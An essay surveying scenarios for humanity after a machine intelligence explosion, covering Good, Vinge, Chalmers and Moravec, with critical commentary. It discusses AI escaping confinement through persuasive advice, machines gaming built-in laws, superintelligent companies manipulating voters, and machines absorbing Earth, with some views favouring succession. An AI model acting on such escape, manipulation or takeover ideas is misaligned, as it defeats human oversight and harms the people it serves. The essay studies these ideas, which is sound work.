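# What becomes of humans after a machine intelligence explosion: the main scenarios and how they have been judged

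## The intelligence explosion and the places it might leave for humans

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by each generation of machines designing a more capable one. If nothing stopped it, it would end in superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. Many people call this the "technological singularity", though some meanings of that term do not require machines that design machines. For decades, people discussed the idea mostly outside universities, in science fiction, internet forums and popular books.

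Writers argue about whether an intelligence explosion can happen and what it would mean for the people alive at the time. Humans might die out, live on apart from the machines, live among them with much less power, or become something like the machines themselves. The arguments about human prospects depend heavily on the arguments about the explosion, because how fast the machines improve, and in what respects, largely determines how much say humans would have in the outcome.

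### The 1965 argument

The modern idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician Irving John Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that people remember takes up a few sentences. Most of the paper deals with how to build the machine, with sections on information retrieval, assemblies of brain cells and a theory of meaning.

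I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...".

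The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage but stops just before the condition. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The condition changes the meaning a good deal, because it makes the good outcome depend on humans controlling the machine by a method the machine itself provides. This is awkward, since people who take a machine's advice on how to control it must already trust that advice.

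There is also a gap earlier in the argument. By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than its human makers, but it doesn't follow that the second machine improves on the first by as much, or that the tenth improves on the ninth at all. Most of the later dispute about the explosion concerns this step from one improvement to continued improvement, which needs its own argument despite the word "unquestionably".

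### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has a separate history from Good's "explosion". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge used the word more narrowly in a 1983 magazine column. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered the arrival of superhuman intellect essential. Without it, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

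Vinge uses "singularity" to mean the point at which old models of the world stop working and prediction fails. In a talk to programmers twelve years after the essay, Vinge (2005) explained the name with two analogies. In mathematics, the rules change at a singularity, though nothing need become infinite there. In physics, what lies beyond a singularity is harder to know than what came before. He thought science-fiction writers noticed the problem early because their work involves extrapolating in detail, and they kept reaching a future they could not describe.

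The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the term "singularity" popular, uses it for the accelerating course of technology overall, which he says leads to the merger of humans with machines. Chalmers borrows a classification from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the central idea is accelerating change for Kurzweil, an "event horizon" for Vinge, and the intelligence explosion for Good. One can accept any of these ideas without the others. For example, technology might speed up for centuries with human engineers in charge throughout, or an intelligence explosion might happen slowly enough for people to follow it.

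There is a stricter sense too, close to the mathematical one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time. Suppose that machine designers need two years to produce successors twice as fast as themselves. The successors need one year for the same work, the next generation six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

within which an infinite number of generations would have come and gone. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent, intelligence would pass every finite level as well. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers says at once. He mentions it to separate a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion (either could occur without the other) and keeps the word "singularity" for what Good described.

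### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers wanted to lay the argument out so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the step that fails. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" in his usage is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he pictures as at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His argument, with the deadlines that he attaches, comes to this:

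1. Humans will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades.
3. AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take one.

Every line of his argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which lets him postpone the question of whether the machines would be conscious. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

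Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would behave intelligently. He adds an argument from evolution: a process without foresight produced human intelligence, so people with foresight should be able to produce it faster. After 26 commentaries on the article appeared, he gave the evolutionary argument only a supporting role in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might be an extraordinary fluke even though it evolved here, since only planets where it evolved have anyone to judge how easy it was.

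The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible, because engineers can usually improve a program or learning algorithm once they have one that works. Emulation would still help indirectly, since many emulated researchers on fast hardware could look for an extendible method.

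The third premise contains the explosion. Let G measure the relevant ability, let AI₀ be the human designers, and let AI₁ be the first system better than its makers, by a factor δ greater than 1. If every system can produce a successor better than itself by at least the same factor, then after n generations

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀).

With δ at 1.1, or a 10% gain per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, producing AI+ but never AI++.

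The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this objection and called the argument unsound, since a series of shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require a minimum step between generations. This answers the charge of a formal mistake, but a believer in diminishing returns doubts that the minimum step will always be available, and Chalmers grants that one may question this. His positive evidence is rather thin. He says that small differences among humans can produce large differences in what they design, as when Alan Turing helped to give the world the computer while an average person gives it nothing comparable. The example is suggestive, but nobody could estimate a growth rate from it. As a fallback, he argues that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

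Chalmers classes diminishing returns as a structural obstacle. Two other structural obstacles are that intelligence might have a limit not far above the human level, and that humans might fall just short of being able to design anything smarter than themselves. He thinks these two are unlikely, mainly because it would be a strange coincidence for evolution to have stopped at such a point.

He also considers correlation obstacles. The ability that improves itself might be narrow, such as skill at programming, and might not bring along the abilities that people care about. This matters more for the fate of humans than its place in the article suggests, because an explosion in scientific ability is more plausible than one in wisdom or happiness, and a world with much more scientific ability but little more wisdom or happiness could be a bad place to live. Chalmers answers that a good enough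 designer could build systems with the missing qualities even if it lacked them itself, though it might not choose to.

The remaining obstacles are manifestation obstacles, where the capacity exists but goes unused. They include disasters, shortages of energy or money, and lack of motivation. People might decide against building the machines, or the machines might not build successors. Chalmers considers these obstacles the most serious and thinks lack of motivation is the most likely to matter. In its most careful form, the case for an explosion is therefore conditional on neither people nor machines deciding against it.

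### Confinement, animals and amplified humans

Vinge's essay, written for a NASA symposium in March 1993, lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He did not think anyone could prevent it for long, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a government that forbids it merely gives that advantage to someone else. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent AI+ (AI beyond the human level). They thought not, for much the same reason: prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

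Vinge allowed that the event might never come. If the brain's computing power had been badly underestimated, he wrote, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century because engineers could no longer manage the complexity of their designs. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up", and the result would look like both a golden age and the end of progress.

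The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed that if people could not prevent superhuman machines, they might contain them, either by physical confinement or by rules built into the machines, so that humans could examine the results and use them safely. Vinge argues against physical confinement with a thought experiment. A person is locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Over a few years, Vinge argues, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. The masters would open the door themselves, because they keep the prisoner for the advice and the advice is good. Chalmers later came to a similar view of machines confined to a simulated world.

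Vinge thinks built-in rules would fail because of competition. A machine with rules strict enough for safety would be clearly less able than one without them, and rivals would build the abler machine. His story of the locked house applies even to a single careful owner, but it depends on the machine, like a human prisoner, having some aim that confinement frustrates. The argument about rules does not require such an aim, but it would no longer hold if all the builders accepted the same rules and could check on one another.

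The prisoner in the house is only a human who thinks faster, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity." He complains that most speculation goes no further. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, and he clearly expects that it would not. The gap between humans and strongly superhuman minds might be roughly like the gap between dogs and humans.

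He complains that Good described the runaway but not its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Human extinction is possible, and he thinks it may not be the most frightening possibility. "Think of the different ways we relate to animals," he writes. He sets aside some of the cruder physical abuses as implausible and imagines something closer to employment. A world of superior minds would still have plenty of uses for something about as capable as a person, in embedded devices or as subordinate parts of larger minds. Some of these workers would only process signals. Others would be quite humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. None of them need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to what people now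 call human.

Vinge says he has only analogies to go on. In a later talk, he lists the treatment of animals under "nightmare analogies" and links the danger to speed. A "hard takeoff" would take hours or days, which sounded nightmarish to him. A "soft takeoff" over years might leave time to plan, and even to build goodwill between people and the new minds.

Vinge answers the animal comparison with one hopeful idea, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he credits to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He calls it wonderful and paradoxical, and reports that most of his friends do not believe it. It is hard to see what a superior would gain by following the rule. Ordinary reciprocity works because the other party can return or withhold a favour, and an inferior often can do neither. The rule would make sense as a policy among minds that each expect to meet a stronger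 one some day, but nothing obliges the strongest mind to take part. Vinge suggests, more modestly, that if humans managed to follow the rule, that would be some sign that such kindness is possible in the universe. By this test, the human record with animals is discouraging evidence.

The rule's attribution to Good deserves some caution, because Vinge remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it, and he asked for help in his bibliography. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the essay published in *Whole Earth Review*, leaves out the rule.

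Vinge preferred to make people more intelligent, an approach he called intelligence amplification. It was already happening, though no one described it that way. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence. He also thought this approach would be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans and engineers would only have to build on the result. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, artists to work jointly with graphics programs, and users to guide decision-support software as much as it informed them. In the longer term, he imagined direct links between brains and computers, and noted that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims.

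He had hoped that this route would prove clearly safer, but admits that it did not. Amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and a mind that engineers built from nothing might be gentler than one that started from "fang and talon". This is an unusual concession from someone who favours enhancement, and it implies that keeping humans in the line of descent also preserves their vices.

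Even the best case troubled Vinge. In it, humans become their own successors, while unenhanced humans, who prefer to keep roughly the minds and bodies of today, are treated kindly and perhaps appear to be masters of godlike slaves. The others would be nearly immortal. But a mind that never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and a mind that keeps growing may have little fellow-feeling left for the person it once was. Vinge came to doubt that "good" and "evil", in their usual senses, fit a world in which minds can merge and copy parts of themselves.

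### Four places and two kinds of value

Chalmers thinks humans have four options in a world with AI+ or AI++. The first is extinction. The second is isolation, in which humans live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one party has moved into a virtual world. The third is inferiority, in which they share a world with the machines as lesser beings. The fourth is integration, in which they become superintelligent themselves. Vinge's essay discusses extinction, illustrates inferiority with the animal comparison, and presents amplification as a route to integration, but it contains almost nothing on isolation.

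Chalmers ranks the options by human self-interest and prefers integration. He finds extinction obviously undesirable and says isolation would strike many people as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism, blind to progress elsewhere. He objects that inferiority may be unworkable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people can, and that it threatens to diminish the significance of human lives. He grants that inferiority would look better if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

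He gives these reasons in less than a page, and they are not equally strong. The point about speed is factual, and it weighs most against arrangements in which humans have to keep up with machines, for example by competing for work or taking part in decisions. People living among machines that looked after them would not need to keep up. The point about significance is a judgement about what makes a life worthwhile. Someone who does not think a life's worth depends on how it compares with the lives of more capable beings has little reason to share that judgement, and might prefer inferiority among kind machines, or isolation with ample resources, to integration.

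Chalmers expects that integration would in the long run require people to give up their biological brains entirely to match the speed of machines. They could do this by replacing the brain part by part or by uploading, which means moving a person from brain to computer. Whether the person would survive this is a separate question. Anyone who declines integration and stays unenhanced ends up in one of the other three places, so a single future could contain several of the four at once, with some people integrated and others isolated or inferior.

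Chalmers's distinction between subjective and objective value shows why the ranking would need a separate defence from any other standpoint. Subjective value is how good a world is for oneself and the people one cares about, which is not a matter of taste. Objective value is how good it is, from a neutral standpoint, that such a world exists. The two differ most over succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the leading form of intelligent life, whether or not any humans survive. If machines replaced humans entirely, that would plausibly be bad for humans, but there is a case that it would be good impartially, at least for someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity. Chalmers does not endorse this case. He also applies the distinction to the choice of route. Emulating and enhancing humans has much to recommend it for humans, but when the alternative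 is to create an objectively better species, he can see the moral calculation going either way.

The place humans get may depend mostly on what the machines value. Chalmers treats talk of machine "values" as a working assumption, and allows that a superintelligence might be too foreign for it to hold. He writes that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. If it valued humans only as it valued all conscious or intelligent life, their chances would be unclear. He contrasts David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being can have any goals with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, a superintelligence would be supermoral and presumably benign. Chalmers leans towards Hume. So must anyone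 who worries that machines might treat humans as humans treat animals, since that comparison assumes that great intelligence can easily coexist with indifference to inferiors, as it has in humans.

All four places assume that humans and machines are separate. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen, one of the commentators on the article, disputes this. In his view, intelligence depends on interaction with the world, so it cannot grow without limit inside a computer, and a network that includes people grows instead. If he is right, humans would already be part of the network that becomes superintelligent, and it would make little sense to ask whether it will keep them, ignore them or let them in. He adds that a lack of values, like a shortage of resources, could slow any supposed explosion to a gradual convergence.

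Chalmers answers that the argument never equated intelligence with information processing in isolation. If a body and an environment are essential, engineers can build a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or emulate the surroundings together with the brain, which takes more computing power. And if values require a rich environment, a machine in a rich environment can have them. This seems right, since embodiment gives no reason to think that the environment must contain humans, but it does less to answer a worry about pace. A system that learns by acting in the world has to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built, and running it faster does not shorten the wait. Such delays are compatible with Chalmers's timetable of decades and centuries but not with a hard takeoff in days. The reply also does not settle what is growing at present, while people and machines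 still do AI research together.

### The evidence in late 2026

Evidence on whether an explosion has begun now comes from the AI companies themselves. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on what would follow if AI systems took over AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, cites two company reports. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, against 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The authors think that the feedback could compress years of progress into months or less, although, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν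 κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they accept that hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could prevent it. A rising share of automated work does not settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI systems suffice to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute, and they distinguish this from full automation of AI research, which other writers have treated as sufficient for it. Fast progress does not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026)

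 contains a model in which the deciding quantity compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. A system can pass that threshold before any acceleration becomes visible, and progress can be rapid below it. This is the old worry about diminishing returns with a number attached, and the company figures, which record how much of the work machines do, do not supply the number. The feedback loop exists; whether it can sustain itself is still unknown.

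## Moravec's retired humanity and its robot successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined humanity occupying most of Chalmers's four places in turn. People first live as pensioners of their machines. Some then leave Earth and become superintelligent, and in the end the machines and former humans in space absorb the planet and everyone still on it. He called such machines "mind children" in the title of a 1988 book. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) explains how each stage leads to the next, and two years later he defended the stages in a *Wired* interview with the science-fiction writer Charles Platt. Platt's *Superhumanism* also quotes Vinge, who placed Moravec beyond the "wildest extremes" of the other technological optimists and added that he meant it as praise.

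Moravec's machines arrive slowly for an intelligence explosion. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade from 2000 on, with the brainpower of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and a human in turn. The first would follow fixed programs. The second would learn from "conditioning" programs that reward some results and penalise others. The third would rehearse tasks in a simulation of its surroundings, and the fourth would reason well enough to carry out an instruction such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". He told Platt that by about 2040 there would be no job that people could do better, and he gave the whole projection at least even odds. Voters would need those decades to arrange their own support before their labour lost its value.

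### A pension that starts at birth

Moravec expected that almost everyone would end up serving or amusing other people while robots grew the food and made the goods. This automation would create a shortage of customers before it brought leisure. Such a service economy depends on customers who earn their money in farming and manufacturing and spend some of it on services, because service workers use that money to buy food. Robots do not buy services, so money would accumulate in the basic industries as the last human workers left them. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

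Companies could replace their workers with robots, but they could not replace their shareholders unless the shareholders sold. Everyone else might live by selling services to the shareholders. Moravec compared this arrangement to a feudal society with robots as the serfs, and he doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with it.

James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should receive stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec thought the American social security system could support everyone with less upheaval. It already moves money from workers to retirees, and he expected it to need a subsidy from general taxes once the baby boomers retired. Legislators could enlarge that subsidy with taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age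 until it approached birth. He chose the word "pension" to describe "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

A citizen with stock owns part of the company, the kind of claim Robin Hanson's later scenario relies on, whereas a pensioner depends entirely on the law that taxes the company. By 1999, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec foresaw entire corporations with no human employees or investors. People would be able to influence these corporations only by helping to write the laws that govern them.

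Moravec did not expect retired humans to be miserable. He argued that evolution had prepared people rather well for the life of the idle rich, since hunter-gatherers in a good climate could feed themselves for several days with an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking. He cited Switzerland and the Gulf oil states as modern examples, where foreign labourers do the work that robots would do. Gulf citizens seemed content to him, and he thought the only danger to their stability came from neighbouring countries whose poor majorities had less reason to like things as they were. In his scenario, the danger to retired humans also comes from outside their society.

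### Why the companies would go on paying

The companies would be far more intelligent than the people taxing them, so Moravec has to explain why they would keep paying. His explanation is partly legal. A corporation can own property and sign contracts, but it has no right to life, and a government can fine or dissolve it even if it has no human staff to punish. Humans would keep the vote and never extend it to robots. He expected some debate about this but few qualms, because engineers can build a robot that enjoys its position, whereas a human slave has inherited needs that the owner must suppress.

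Robot companies would also be tied to humans economically. Tax would be a company's largest expense and human customers its main source of income, so companies would compete to please the people whose pensions their taxes fund. They could presumably mine, build and do research without selling anything to humans, so they need human customers mainly because they have to pay tax. The economic tie therefore holds only as long as the legal one does, because a company that couldn't be taxed would have little reason to please people.

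Moravec relies mostly on the design of the machines. A corporate mind would have powerful modules for reasoning and simulation, but much simpler conditioning modules would determine which outcomes it wanted. Lawmakers could build into these simpler modules something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, expanded to cover perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights included and weights for settling conflicts. Moravec thought a company built this way would have no wish to cheat and would even be happy to die to stay within the law.

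He admits that such companies might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, and he allows for a period of tuning to correct this. Tuning works when someone notices the misreading, which gets harder as the reasoning modules get better at finding plans that satisfy the letter of the rules. To deal with accidents and sabotage, he adds "police" clauses that would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue company, by refusing to trade with it or by force. Antitrust clauses would make an overgrown company split up. These measures suit cases where companies go wrong one at a time, but every company would share a flaw in the core laws, including the companies responsible for enforcement.

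Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair failures of the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws inside them. He called this work the most important thing humanity would ever do and a job for the best minds of the century. The pension scheme therefore describes what success would look like but leaves the hardest part, the design, to people who had yet to start on it.

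Even if the scheme worked, people would give up some of their independence. Common goods would be too cheap to earn much, so companies would have to keep inventing things for jaded customers, using ever more accurate models of human psychology. Moravec wrote that the superintelligences would be "just doing their job" as they manipulated people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He mentions this in passing, and *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995), a later version of the essay, omits the paragraph. But these customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the companies. A company that understood them well enough could persuade them to accept a lower tax rate without breaking any law, unless its built-in laws kept it out of politics, and Moravec lists no such law.

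Moravec expected people to scatter into small communities, which he calls tribes, and tribes would increasingly set the taxes on companies. A tribe that asked too much would drive its companies away and lose the revenue, so he thought tribes would learn to keep taxes modest. How much voters could collect would depend on where else the companies could go.

### The escape clause

Moravec thought technology would eventually offer a superior artificial substitute for every part of the body and brain, and some people would want to change. A human who became an expandable robot would be dangerous, because the built-in laws bind companies, not people. Banning conversions would drive them underground and lead to "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found out. Complete freedom would let transformed humans trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

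Moravec's compromise lets everyone on Earth improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Those who want to go further must renounce their legal standing as human beings, giving up the subsidised income, the protection of the corporate police, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might let them hedge by leaving behind a copy of themselves, psychologically modified to prefer staying.

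In Chalmers's terms, anyone may choose integration but must then leave Earth, while those who refuse it live in comfortable inferiority among tame machines. This is more generous than banning integration. However, everyone who chooses it moves from a place where laws restrain powerful minds to one where nothing restrains them, so the rule that keeps Earth safe at first also adds to the population that later overwhelms it.

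Leaving also becomes a worse option over time, because anyone who leaves late arrives among minds that have been growing for decades. Moravec thought these minds might routinely eat the latecomers and reuse their matter, energy and useful thoughts. He compares the few who might escape to newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under greedy birds. Others might negotiate good terms for their absorption in advance. Someone born long after the first departures might be absorbed whether they stayed or left, with the choice mainly affecting how soon it happened.

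### How the Exes outgrow Earth

Moravec calls the free inhabitants of space "Exes". Some are ex-humans who used the escape clause, and others are ex-companies. Companies on Earth would face high taxes on large, dangerous facilities but would need enormous research projects to stay ahead of their competitors. They would therefore move the research to the asteroids, where sunlight is plentiful and the vacuum doesn't harm machinery. A small "seed" colony could build the rest from local material. As long as the parent company existed, its research division would send designs home and obey its laws. If the company went out of business, Moravec told Platt, the operation it left in space would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

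The orphaned division still has its built-in laws, but they rarely apply with no people or tax collectors nearby, and no voters are there to insist that it keep them as it redesigns itself. An ordinary bankruptcy can therefore defeat the scheme without any machine rebelling. Lawmakers could try to close this gap, for instance by requiring a division to shut down when its parent fails. Oddly, Moravec does not consider this, although he thought of police clauses and compulsory break-ups. Even with such a rule, the ex-humans, whom he had already freed, could outgrow Earth without any help from orphaned companies.

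The frontier would then develop faster than what Moravec calls "Earth's tame economy", because competition there is fiercer and restrictions are fewer. He gives no growth rates, but any lasting difference would eventually make the space economy much larger than Earth's. If Earth's economy doubled every ten years and the space economy every five, Earth's would grow about a thousandfold in a century and the space economy about a millionfold.

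Exes that keep up would absorb those that do not. Moravec told Platt that open fighting would be rare, since it wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". An Ex surrounded by neighbours could grow only by using its matter better, so it would turn that matter into smaller and faster computing elements, and computation would replace physical activity. Eventually a bubble of thinking matter would expand at close to the speed of light, converting everything it met.

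Earth lies at the centre of the expansion. Moravec describes its defenders as conservative and somewhat backward robots, helpless against a wave that changes the material they are made of. He did not think humanity would last long under these conditions. He told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless" because people would be unable to understand what had happened to them. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his book *Robot*, he accepts that people could induce "tame" superintelligences to support them only "for a while", and that the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

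### What the Exes would keep

Moravec denied that this would be the end of humanity, because he expected the Exes to keep it running as a simulation. His first reason is that doing so would cost them almost nothing. Physicists have derived an upper limit, the Bekenstein bound, on the information that a sphere of matter can hold. By Moravec's figures the limit for one human body is about 10⁴⁵ bits. He estimates that a human brain would take up 10¹⁵ bits, a person with a body and some surroundings 10¹⁸, and the population of the world 10²⁸. The matter of a single body could then, in principle, store

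10⁴⁵ ÷ 10²⁸ = 10¹⁷

populations like the present one. The expanding cyberspace could memorise everything it consumed, and the people inside might "continue to live and grow as if nothing had happened".

The bound leaves so much room that the point about storage would hold even if the estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. But a real machine might not come anywhere near the bound, and running a simulated world takes more than storing one.

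His second reason is that the Exes would take some interest in people. He told Platt that they would care about their human past as people today care about the origins of life. In the 1995 essay he describes a much slighter interest, "rare infinitesimal flickers", which he compares to the occasional thought a human gives to bacteria. He reasons that the minds would be so vast and last so long that even these flickers would replay all of human history an astronomical number of times. He concludes that the present moment is far more likely to be a replay than the original, and that no one needs to worry about this, since a simulated person has to live by the rules of the simulation anyway.

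However, the robots' occasional curiosity about humans would be weak protection. A biologist interested in bacteria may preserve a culture, but may also alter it, starve it or throw it out. Moravec expects faithful replays of history as well as "artistic variations" and complete fictions. A faithful replay would repeat every famine and war for inhabitants he describes as living and feeling, and he does not ask whether they would want to go through it all again.

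The simulated people could not look after themselves either. Moravec pictures cyberspace as a marketplace where minds that can't cover their operating costs shrink and disappear. He compares a human there to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins, because the human mind needs a simulated body and familiar scenery and its competitors don't. People could gradually replace these with programs bought from the AIs, but anyone who replaced enough to compete would have become an AI. Those who stayed human would last only as long as a more powerful mind chose to pay for them.

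Whether any of this counts as survival depends partly on who is meant. The biological species dies out in every version. People who are alive when the wave arrives have the strongest claim to survival, since the Exes copy them directly, and they survive if a conscious copy with all of a person's memories is that person. The Exes would have to reconstruct people who died earlier from traces. In a review of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, the mathematician Roger Penrose called it "a total misconception" to think that computers could recover every detail of the past by running the equations of physics backwards. He wrote that no increase in computing power would make it possible, and that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. If he is right, most of the replays would be inhabited but fictional versions of the past.

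Penrose also describes a view, associated with the philosopher John Searle, that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious. On that view, people who gave up their authority and their bodies would leave the planet to "insentient robots", and no one in the simulated Earth would be conscious. Penrose's own view was that conscious thought involves something no computation can reproduce, so computers would never achieve genuine understanding and people would go on guiding society. He conceded that if both his view and Searle's were wrong and thinking is simply computation, people would have to face something like Moravec's picture.

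Without an answer about consciousness and identity, Moravec can promise only that unusually good records of humanity will be preserved, so it is safest to call the outcome he describes extinction.

### Children, heirs and worthy successors

Moravec also replied that people worry about the wrong thing. "I don't consider it a demise," he told Platt. He argued that the robots would continue humanity, and would no more make it extinct than a new generation of children makes the adults extinct. In the synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec calls them "ourselves in more potent form" and says that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also argued that if humanity stayed as it is, something such as a comet or an unstable sun would eventually destroy it, and that radically changed descendants could survive.

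The comparison with children leaves out two differences. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but the Exes take Earth from people who could otherwise have gone on living there. A new human generation also continues the species, while succession by the Exes ends it. Moravec also applies the comparison unevenly. He puts the machines that support their human parents in "disenfranchised bondage", which is not how parents normally treat children, while the machines that inherit everything have no obligations to the parents.

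What would make a machine an heir, presumably, is that it carried on something its makers cared about. Moravec expected ex-humans to remain decent and ex-companies to keep much of corporate law, because a reputation for honesty is valuable among immortals with long memories. Each Ex would also protect its basic principles in a kind of constitution that it seldom altered. But he adds that Darwinian selection would act on these constitutions, so over time the principles that helped their owners to spread would crowd out the rest. Reputation, for its part, protects those who have something to trade, and the humans on Earth would have very little. The "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge credited to Good, ran into the same difficulty. Penrose found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust such an evolutionary process among programs, since natural selection in biology has had thousands of millions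 of years of practice. He was alarmed at how calmly Moravec viewed the loss of all human control. (He kept the word "horrific" for a passage in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer.)

According to Platt, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum went further and complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt does not give Weizenbaum's reasons. The comparison is unfair to Moravec's proposal, which offers people pensions, severance pay and a choice of how to live. It is stronger as a criticism of his readiness to assume that superior beings have the better claim to the future.

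Moravec told Platt that he only wanted to give people a choice, since nobody has to buy a housecleaning robot or the cleverer model that follows it. But in the same conversation he said that progress, like natural evolution, is "inflicted on people". A series of voluntary purchases does not mean that people have agreed to the final result, least of all those who bought nothing.

Moravec's idea still has followers in the AI industry. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host, as one guest paraphrased him, marvelled that those present were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead.

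Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the method by which systems learn from reward), makes a more sober case. He is also helping to build the successors: Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he has co-founded Oak Lab to develop agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps:

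1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

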